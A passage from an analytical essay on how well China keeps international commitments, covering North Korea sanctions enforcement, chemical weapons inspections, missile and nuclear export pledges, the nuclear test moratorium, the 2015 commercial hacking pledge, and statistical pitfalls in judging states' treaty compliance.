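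This time Beijing made no exception for coal already in transit. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the suspension covered import applications that customs had received but not yet processed. Before the announcement, and a day after a North Korean missile test, the port of Wenzhou had reportedly rejected a coal cargo worth about $1 million, according to Reuters' *China to suspend all imports of coal from North Korea* (2017).

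The suspension cost North Korea less than it seemed to. From December to February, China had already bought coal worth 91% of the combined limits for December 2016 and all of 2017. The Congressional Research Service therefore put the real loss at perhaps $30 million. The suspension roughly offset the value of China's December purchases above the limit. It also held for most of the year, with China reporting imports of North Korean coal in only two later months of 2017, August and September, according to Engineering News' *China's 2017 coal imports from Russia surge after N Korea ban*. Some of that coal was probably already waiting at Chinese ports.

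### Recorded trade since the full ban

North Korea's total exports fell 86%, from $1.772 billion in 2017 to $243 million in 2018. These figures come from South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, as reported in Sputnik's *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026). Its total trade with China fell less steeply because North Korea kept buying Chinese goods.

| Period | China–North Korea trade, from Chinese customs data |
|---|---|
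| 2013 | More than $6.5 billion |
| 2017 | About $5 billion |
| 2018 | About $2.4 billion |
| 2019 | $2.79 billion |
| 2021 | About $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $2.74 billion |
| January–October 2026 | $2.53 billion |

The 2021 low in trade is weak evidence of Chinese enforcement, since North Korea had closed its own border to keep out Covid-19. The recovery since then is also weak evidence of violations. *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji, 2026) reported in June that trade had reached a nine-year high as Xi visited Pyongyang, but much of that trade is legal. North Korea mainly sells China wigs and false eyelashes, and the UN has not banned its tungsten, according to a July 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. North Korea's recorded exports in 2025 were only $469 million, about a quarter of the 2017 level.

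Even so, some of the trade looks illegal. Sokolin and Hou (2026), in *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August*, found "likely sanctioned leisure goods" in China's official figures. According to AsiaOne, recent visitors say Chinese car brands have become ubiquitous in Pyongyang. Resolution 2397 bans the sale of vehicles to North Korea, so many of those cars probably arrived in breach of it, whether through customs, smugglers or a third country.

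### How violations come to light

China reports its own customs data, but the data can still expose a breach, as it did with the coal imports of December 2016. China's regular customs figures leave out goods that traders don't declare and the crude oil that China pumps to North Korea through a pipeline. The missing oil is probably the main reason KOTRA's figure for trade between the two countries in 2025 is $3.07 billion, about $330 million more than China's.

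Investigators track coal and fuel shipments at sea by combining ship-tracking data with satellite images. Large ships carry transmitters that broadcast their identity and position. A captain who wants to hide a visit to North Korea can switch the transmitter off, so investigators look for ships that vanish from the tracking data and reappear days later. They then search satellite images for the same ship in a North Korean port or alongside another vessel at sea. An image can show that two ships met, but usually not how much cargo they exchanged.

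A UN panel of experts compiled this evidence from 2009 to 2024. Its eight members, including one from China and one from Russia, collected intelligence from governments, wrote to ship owners and banks, and asked the countries concerned for explanations. The panel could not search ships or enter Chinese ports.

### The panel's findings and China's replies

In a 2020 report, the panel estimated that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019. North Korean ships had transferred about 2.8 million tonnes of it to Chinese barges, many of which unloaded at ports on Hangzhou Bay and along the Yangtze. The figures came from a UN member state. If they are right, North Korea was exporting about 5.5 million tonnes a year, a quarter of the 22.5 million that China had imported from it in 2016. The ban had therefore ended most of the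 coal trade, but large illegal shipments were still reaching Chinese ports.

The panel found that tankers had delivered several times the yearly cap on fuel in the first nine months of 2020. It had to assume how full each tanker was, so it calculated totals for different loads. The United States had already asked the Security Council's sanctions committee in 2018 and 2019 to declare that North Korea had exceeded the cap. China and Russia said they needed more information, which blocked the requests because the committee decides by consensus. They had reason to question the estimates, but neither offered a better count. Without a declaration, countries could legally keep selling fuel as if the cap had not been reached. The tankers sailed under several flags, so their deliveries are weaker evidence about China's own conduct than the barges are.

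China told the UN in 2019 that it had sent home more than half of its North Korean workers in 2018, but gave no number. Nobody could check the claim without knowing how many there had been. In the panel's last report, in March 2024, one member state estimated that more than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in about 40 countries.

China generally told the panel that it enforced the resolutions strictly and that accusations needed solid evidence. In several cases, it also said its own inquiries had found no violation.

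### A monitoring team without China

In March 2024, thirteen members of the Security Council voted to renew the panel and China abstained. Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. China had argued that sanctions should not last indefinitely, but its abstention did not end the panel.

That October, the United States and ten of its partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace it. The team published a report in May 2025 on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, and another in October 2025 on North Korean hackers and IT workers. Its third report, on overseas labour, came out in September 2026 (Jung 2026, *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year*).

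The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Koreans work in China. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived from January 2025 to January 2026. In a joint statement reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026), the eleven governments say that North Korea takes 80–90% of the wages its workers earn abroad.

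The MSMT is less neutral than the panel was, since it has no Chinese or Russian members and relies on governments that want tougher enforcement. The team warned nearly all the countries it named before publishing, but printed only replies that contained new and substantive information. The upper estimate for China is three and a half times the lower one, but even the lower one is 20,000 more than the resolution allows, apart from narrow exceptions such as refugees.

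In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union again called for enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

North Korea's illegal coal trade has clearly continued since the panel closed, but whether it has grown is uncertain. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a study by a Seoul human rights group and Data Desk, a British research group. They counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. The count includes ships carrying legal goods, and it could also rise if satellites took more pictures. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025. The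 human rights group calls that a "bare minimum", but it is well below the panel's figure for 2019.

### Can Beijing enforce the sanctions when it wants to?

The 2017 suspension is good evidence that China can enforce sanctions, at least at large ports, because two national agencies stopped an import worth about $1 billion a year almost overnight. Reports of looser enforcement became common in 2018, after Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, visited Beijing that March and began talks with Trump. Chinese customs still had its staff and equipment, but the politics had changed, since Beijing was repairing its relationship with Pyongyang and starting a trade war with Washington.

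A rival explanation is that the strict period was campaign-style enforcement, which is hard to keep up, and that smugglers then learned to avoid the checks. That could be true for only some goods, so the five questions need separate answers for each kind of violation.

Smuggling by small traders is the best example of weak local enforcement. The border is about 1,400 kilometres long, and in places the rivers that mark it are narrow enough to wade across. Local traders profit from the smuggling, and sometimes so do the officials who ignore it. Beijing could post more guards, but it could not stop every boat carrying seafood or phones. But coal is far too bulky to enter China this way in large amounts.

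Ships are harder to police than ports. South Korean intelligence suspects that sellers forge papers to pass North Korean coal off as Russian. China imported 25.3 million tonnes of Russian coal in 2017, so customs officers could easily miss an extra million, and the forgeries may deceive Beijing too. But the panel repeatedly sent China the names of suspect ships, and resolution 2397 requires a country to seize a ship in its port if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Cambodia, with far fewer resources, has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Kim, 2026). It acted under American pressure, and three seizures don't prove that it polices its ports well, but they suggest that a willing government can act on specific information. China's failure to stop the barges probably began as weak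 enforcement and became toleration as the warnings accumulated.

The entry of North Korean workers is the clearest case of China's central government intentionally allowing sanctions violations. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous sources, reported that about 1,000 workers entered through the border city of Dandong in five days in April 2026, bound for clothing and food factories. National border officers control that crossing. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China says that Chinese authorities also accepted new workers for seafood plants after the border reopened in August 2023.

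The main defence of China is that the pandemic stopped North Korean workers from going home. The Week's *North Korea's stranded migrant workers* explains that the pandemic closed North Korea's border a month after the December 2019 deadline for their return, leaving tens of thousands stranded abroad. This could excuse China for hosting workers who couldn't leave in 2020, although they should already have gone home by then. It can't explain why new workers arrived after the border reopened.

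China also appears to know where many of the North Korean workers are and to remove them when it chooses. Daily NK's *China deports 120 North Korean workers, straining ties with Pyongyang* (2024) reports that authorities sent home the workers of a garment factory in Dandong in September 2024. The Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations* describes an expulsion the same month, perhaps the same one, after police caught one worker wandering the city without permission. If the articles' anonymous sources are right, officials were enforcing local discipline more than the UN resolution.

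In July 2024, reports claimed that Beijing, annoyed by North Korea's closeness to Russia, had demanded that all the North Korean workers leave. China dismissed this as "fiction", according to The Asia Business Daily's *China dismisses allegations of demanding all North Korean workers' return as "fiction"*. China was denying that it had demanded the departures that the resolution had required since 2019. No leaked order shows that national leaders approved the new arrivals, but central agencies very likely knew about them, because thousands of workers entered through official checkpoints for more than a year.

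### Trying to ease sanctions and failing to apply them

China has long said that sanctions should bring North Korea to negotiations and ease as diplomacy advances. Resolution 2397 partly supports this view, since in it the Security Council said it was prepared to "strengthen, modify, suspend or lift" the measures in light of North Korea's compliance. In December 2019 and again in 2021, China and Russia circulated drafts that would have lifted the bans on North Korean seafood and textile exports and ended the requirement that countries send North Korean workers home, but neither draft came to a vote.

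Proposing those changes was lawful and broke no promise. But only the Security Council can change the sanctions, so China was still bound by them when the proposal failed, even if it believed they were outdated. The first draft appeared about a week before the deadline for sending workers home, which suggests that Beijing knew the duty applied and wanted to end it.

The same paragraph of resolution 2397 also says that if North Korea tests another intercontinental missile, the Council "will take action" to restrict its petroleum supplies further. North Korea launched such missiles in 2022, and the United States proposed lower caps on crude oil and refined fuel. China and Russia vetoed the proposal that May, with China arguing that more sanctions would make the situation worse. The veto was legal, and the paragraph commits the Council as a whole without saying how large the cut should be. Still,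 China had voted for a resolution that promised tighter limits after this kind of test, and it then blocked them.

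## Chemical weapons, weapons exports, nuclear testing and commercial hacking

The sanctions on North Korea restrict trade that matters far more to North Korea than to China. In four other security pledges, China promised to give up things of strategic value: chemical weapons, sales of missile and nuclear technology, nuclear test explosions, and the theft of foreign companies' secrets. These pledges are therefore more similar to AI restraint. Outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

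### Chemical weapons and the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and requires members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China joined at the start and declared that it had once run a small offensive programme. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China has since verifiably destroyed the production facilities it declared.

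OPCW inspections are good evidence that China opens factories and clean-up sites to foreign inspectors, but weak evidence about China's old chemical weapons programme. The Arms Control Association writes that more than 500 inspections have verified the end of that programme, but most of them had another purpose. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) lists 621 inspections by April 2023, of which 475 were visits under the treaty's rules for the chemical industry and the other 146 concerned munitions that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

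The inspections also cover only a small share of the industry. China declared 1,390 sites large enough to inspect, about 28% of the world total. It received 84 industry inspections between 2018 and April 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. At that pace, inspectors would need almost 90 years to visit every site once, although they concentrate on the riskier ones. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

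American accusations have become much milder. NTI records that the State Department, in its report for 2001, accused China of running an active offensive research programme and possibly hiding a stockpile. By 2005 the department no longer had enough information to say whether the research programme existed. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had declared everything, and it cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, at a pharmaceutical factory. A year later it concluded that China "has made an accurate declaration" of its past programme. The inspections may have helped change its mind, but so could new intelligence.

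The remaining American concern is about newer research. Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, report that the State Department could not decide whether China was meeting its obligations, because of Chinese work on toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents". The latter are drugs, such as strong sedatives, that an army could turn into weapons. Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The Statesman quotes later wording that the United States "cannot certify" that China complies. The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting that China "appears to be violating" the convention.

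Whether the research is allowed depends on its purpose, as it does under the biological treaty, so visits to declared factories are unlikely to settle the question. If the research did break the treaty, weak local enforcement would be a poor explanation, because the institutes belong to the armed forces. The public evidence on the old programme, though, supports the view that China complied.

China also had good reasons to join the convention. The treaty obliges Japan to remove its abandoned munitions from Chinese soil. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so not joining would have hurt China's large chemical industry. And because China has nuclear weapons, it had less need for chemical ones. Beijing is much less willing to support inspectors who assign blame. By its own account, it voted five years in a row against OPCW budgets that paid for identifying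 who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

### Nuclear and missile exports

In 1992 China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Its other main promises to restrict exports were political pledges, mostly made to the United States, which usually gave something in return.

| Date | China's pledge | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
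| February 1992 | To follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting countries | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1991 |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1993 |
| May 1996 | Not to help nuclear facilities that are closed to international inspectors | Decided against sanctions over a sale to Pakistan |
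| October 1997 | Not to start new nuclear projects with Iran | Opened the way for American firms to sell China reactors |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | Waived sanctions for past sales and agreed to resume licensing satellite launches |

The 1994 pledge settled a dispute about the earlier pledge. China had supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles or their parts, and it argued that the M-11 fell outside the guidelines because its advertised range was 280 km. But the missile could fly farther with a lighter warhead. In 1994 the two governments agreed to judge a missile by its inherent capability, which closed the loophole.

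China made the 1996 pledge after a company owned by its state nuclear company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium, to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory. Washington's obligation to impose sanctions depended partly on whether the Chinese government had knowingly helped, and the State Department decided it lacked the evidence to say so. State ownership alone does not prove that senior leaders knew of a fairly small sale.

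Evan Medeiros, who later worked on China policy in Barack Obama's White House, studied these decisions in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). He found that American diplomacy, which combined sanctions with incentives, was a major and lasting cause of China's policy change. Chinese officials gradually came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China too, but they had few laws or trained staff for controlling exports. China made more progress on nuclear exports than on missile exports, partly because Beijing linked missile sales to American arms sales to Taiwan.

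His account fits the timing in the table, since China usually made concessions when sanctions or a valuable deal were at stake. It is less useful for judging whether China later kept its pledges. In September 2001, less than ten months after the last pledge, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. China published its missile export rules in August 2002.

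Since then, most American complaints have concerned firms that sell parts and materials with both civilian and military uses. In 2014 US prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a businessman from north-eastern China, with using front companies to supply Iran's missile programme. American officials had complained to Beijing about him for years. Hernández and Quinn report that the State Department found in 2022 that China had failed to keep its November 2000 pledge, and that the United States had sanctioned three Chinese entities the year before. The department gave no details of what they had sold. The United States sanctioned more Chinese suppliers in 2023 and 2024 over sales to Pakistan's missile programme, and in 2025 over sales to Iran's. China generally rejects such sanctions, saying they have no basis in international law.

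No inspectors check these pledges, so most of the evidence comes from American intelligence that outsiders rarely see. The missile chapter of the U.S. State Department's April 2025 report contains no accusations against any country. That is weak evidence of improvement, because accusations could appear in the report's secret annexes.

Weak enforcement plausibly explains many sales by small firms. NTI describes the same problem with chemical exports: regulators lacked staff and expertise, and local officials may have been unwilling to confront powerful state-owned companies. China has also stopped some shipments to Iran and North Korea, including sodium cyanide. Weak enforcement explains much less well the sales by a trader whom American officials had named repeatedly. Beijing had specific warnings and the power to act, so its failure to stop him looks like toleration.

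It would not explain help at the government level either. In December 2021, CNN reported that American agencies believed Saudi Arabia was building ballistic missiles with Chinese assistance. If those missiles can carry nuclear weapons, China's help would break its November 2000 pledge. China said its dealings with Saudi Arabia were normal cooperation and violated no international law.

### Nuclear testing: a kept moratorium and an unproven charge

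China carried out 45 known nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. It announced a moratorium from 30 July 1996, the day after its last test, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The moratorium is a political pledge, and the treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not. A government that has signed a treaty should still avoid defeating its purpose, so a secret nuclear explosion would breach more than a political pledge.

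The treaty bans any nuclear explosion, however small. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's negotiators understood this to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. A government may therefore blow up nuclear material with ordinary explosives as long as the chain reaction dies out. From a distance, it can be very hard to tell a legal experiment from an illegal one that barely sustains a chain reaction.

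On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Until then the US government had expressed only "concerns" about Chinese testing. He said that China was also preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT, and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Another official later gave the time of the test as 9:18 GMT and its seismic magnitude as 2.75.

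Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's monitoring body, said its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates he gave put them about 60 km apart, though the location of such faint events is uncertain. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller. Floyd concluded that this data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

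The American claim relies largely on data from a station in Kazakhstan, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as part of the same network. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region, the location of China's old test site. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they often are in an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

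Decoupling could explain why the signal was so weak. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites, detonating a test in a cavity in hard rock can make it look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. But a small earthquake or a mining blast would also produce a weak signal, so the weak signal can't count as evidence of concealment by itself.

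The political timing of the accusation gives some reason for caution. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation. Six months before Trump's announcement, and almost five years after the alleged test, the State Department had reported no new public issues with China's moratorium. American agencies may have kept the evidence secret or reinterpreted old data, but the government has not explained the change.

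China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. In *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), China's envoy in Vienna argues that the monitoring body found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, which "fully demonstrates" that the charge is false. That goes too far, because the network can't reliably identify a test this small. Six days after the envoy spoke, Floyd issued a more detailed statement that left the cause open.

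The 2020 test therefore remains a serious but unproven allegation. If it happened, China's leaders almost certainly approved it, and using decoupling to muffle it would have been deliberate evasion by the state. The evidence against larger tests is much stronger. Monitors would very probably have detected an undisguised explosion of 500 tonnes or more, and nobody has identified one in China since 1996.

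That restraint has probably put China at some disadvantage. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992, so it has far more data for checking weapon designs by computer. Small secret tests would only partly help China catch up. Explosions under 100 tons are useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve warhead designs. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presents the 30-year moratorium as evidence of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility", and the record supports that description for larger tests.

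The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. China and the United States could both help to settle the matter by ratifying it. In the meantime the two governments have held confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that they have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China raised first. The offer counts slightly in China's favour, but a visit six years after a single small test might reveal little about it unless inspectors could drill at Lop Nur. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off ordinary explosives underground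 on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting small nuclear tests.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In Washington on 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced their understanding on hacking. Each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal their intellectual property, such as trade secrets and private commercial data, or "knowingly support" others who did. The promise applied only when a government acted "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

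The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) and the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) use the same wording for the pledge. This makes it clearer than the 2026 understanding on military AI, which only the American side has described. But the wording still lets a government argue that it did not know what hackers on its territory were doing, or that it stole an aircraft design for its air force and not for a company. The pledge never covered ordinary spying on governments and armies.

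The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year. Neither could inspect the other's computers, so evidence of a violation had to come from victims, security companies and intelligence agencies.

The best-known evidence from the first year is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests, and counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into networks in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China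 appeared to be keeping its promise.

The break-ins did not stop completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups got into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four companies connected with semiconductors, where FireEye saw no theft of data. In 2016, one group returned to an American software company it had first hacked in 2012. It looked at files on navigation projects but did not copy them out of the network. The group may have been preparing to steal something, or it may have been following new orders. Navigation technology also has military uses, so even a theft would not clearly have broken the pledge.

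### Why did the observed break-ins fall?

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met, so the pledge can't have started it, though it may have contributed to the later part. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, the sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the summit approached. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

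American pressure fits the timing of the decline in Chinese hacking better. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, the first such charges against a foreign government's staff. By September 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions, and Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked.

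But Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Some army hackers may have been stealing for companies on the side, in which case stopping them served Xi's own purposes. At the end of 2015 he moved military hacking into a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye credits these reforms, public exposure and American pressure. A single order to all the groups might have produced a coordinated change of behaviour, but FireEye did not see one.

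Chinese hackers may have become better at hiding rather than less active. FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline, since it lost business as attacks became smaller. It cut its revenue forecast for 2016 from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. But it could see only some networks, mostly those of its customers, so it may have missed some attacks.

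### The charges of 2018 and after

Later American charges suggest that FireEye missed a good deal. In December 2018, prosecutors accused two Chinese men of working with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They alleged that the men's group had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies over more than a decade. They also alleged that, from about 2014, the group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems to reach those firms. If the charges are true, part of the apparent decline was a move to targets that were harder to watch. Britain and other allies publicly blamed the same group, and China called the charges fabricated.

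In July 2021 the United States charged four more people over a campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018, and described three of them as officers of the ministry's Hainan branch. But the Justice Department's October 2018 charges against ten people over the theft of jet-engine designs are not evidence of a breach, because the hacking they described ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge.

These are accusations, and most of the accused are in China, out of reach of American courts. But the indictments name individuals, offices and methods, so they are more useful than the brief American claims about missile exports. They also implicate a national intelligence agency. Its branches may choose their own targets, and some of their contractors also steal for their own profit, but a ministry that pays hackers to rob companies is at least knowingly supporting them. Most likely, the army did less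 commercial hacking after 2014, while the ministry continued and then expanded its own. If most of these charges are right, China broke the pledge within about three years, and central officials approved or tolerated it.

### What best explains the better results?

| Pledge | Main outside check | Best result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | International inspectors | Declared production sites destroyed | Military research on drugs and toxins |
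| Exports | Foreign intelligence | Nuclear cooperation with Iran cut back after 1997 | Continuing sales to missile programmes |
| Nuclear testing | Sensors in other countries | No identified explosion since 1996 | Alleged small test in 2020 |
| Commercial hacking | Victims, security firms and foreign intelligence | About 90% fewer observed break-ins in two years | Theft alleged up to 2018 |

China's chemical weapons pledge has the strongest outside check and one of the best results, but China probably kept it more because it has little use for the weapons than because of inspection. Russia has a worse record under the same treaty. The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had finished destroying its declared arsenal. Less than six months later, according to Britain, Russian agents used a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. Inspectors who confirm that a government has destroyed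 its declared weapons may still miss weapons it didn't declare. Inspection does give other countries a reason to believe China's record.

Outside pressure best explains why China's conduct improved on weapons exports and commercial hacking. In both cases, China made concessions when Washington threatened sanctions or offered something valuable, but American complaints continued or returned after the deals. Pressure seems to work better for getting China to make promises than for getting it to keep them. Self-interest is probably the larger cause where restraint has lasted longest. China benefits from the chemical weapons treaty, and an open nuclear test would give the United States and India an excuse to test too.

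Four cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence. The United States pressed China on all four pledges, and Chinese leaders had some interest of their own in each. Compliance is also easier to check in some fields than in others, so a poorly monitored pledge may look better kept than it was, as the hacking pledge did in 2016. International inspectors check only the chemical weapons pledge, which covers a weapon China could easily do without. None of the four cases shows how China behaves when inspectors are checking a pledge to give up something it badly wants.

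## Errors in judging a state's reliability from its treaty record

A count of China's kept and broken promises, the simplest measure of whether it keeps its word, can mislead even if every case is judged correctly. Governments choose which promises to make, and outsiders discover only some of the breaches.

### Easy promises hide the hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the managerial school's finding that governments mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, but think it shows very little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility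 that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments, too, mostly choose treaties they expect to be able to keep.

A model of a tariff agreement shows why treaties that demand more need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Each would gain by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts get larger. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country raises its tariffs again. The threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

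Downs and colleagues found that many arms control treaties also required little. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The later START treaty fits their argument less well, because it cut warheads by about 40% without strong enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say how large the cuts would have been without a treaty.

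An invented example shows how a good record can mislead. Suppose a government has made 100 pledges, and has kept 95% of the 80 easy ones and half of the 20 hard ones:

pledges kept = (80 × 0.95) + (20 × 0.5) = 76 + 10 = 86

The 86% record is accurate, but the best estimate of the government's chance of keeping its next hard pledge is 50%. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 hard pledges, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A government that accepts hard pledges can also look less trustworthy than one that avoids them. If half of this government's pledges had been hard, it would have kept only 72.5% of them, despite being just as reliable.

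The remedy is to sort promises by depth before counting them. Nobody can observe depth directly, but Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend before it. By that test, China's 2030 forest target was shallow and its Phase One purchases from the United States were deep.

### States choose which treaties to join

A second problem is the selection effect. States choose which agreements to join, so a treaty's members may behave well because of the treaty or because only states that already behaved well wanted to join.

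Three papers about an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule show how hard it is to tell these apart. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a country promises not to restrict payments for such things as imports and interest on foreign debt. Countries accept this duty when they choose to and can't formally give it up afterwards.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on 133 countries to compare those that had promised not to restrict payments with those that had made no such promise. She controlled for economic pressures such as slow growth and volatile trade prices. Shortly after lifting earlier restrictions, a country that had not made the promise had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise similar country that had. The gap widened from 18 percentage points to about 27 a little later and had almost vanished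 after six years without restrictions. Simmons concluded that governments kept the promise to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the two groups were too different to compare. She likens the comparison to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The IMF usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they did so.

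Her statistical model estimated the decision to sign together with later behaviour, which let her allow for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as how much a government wants an open economy. She found that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method had credited to the promise. The remaining effect was about 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that.

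Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and also restrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, mostly governments that intend to keep it will sign, and those consequences may still hold them to it when circumstances change. Some countries may also have lifted restrictions because they were about to sign, so part of the improvement before signing may be due to the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which made her estimates unreliable. They argued that most of the difference between her results and the original ones came from how she had handled time in the data, not from selection.

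They then matched between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories that had similar past restrictions, income, trade and other characteristics. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments (95% confidence interval: 3.9 to 43.1).

That interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Matching also can't remove unrecorded differences, which were her main concern. The most reasonable reading is that a treaty can restrain a government somewhat, at least for the first year or two, but simply comparing members with non-members exaggerates the effect.

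China chooses its commitments carefully. The European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021) describes China as wary of making binding commitments on security, sovereignty and human rights, and says it has often refused outside arbitration in the agreements it ratifies. On human rights and climate, China typically limits its commitments so that it doesn't formally breach them. The WTO is an exception because no member can opt out of its dispute system.

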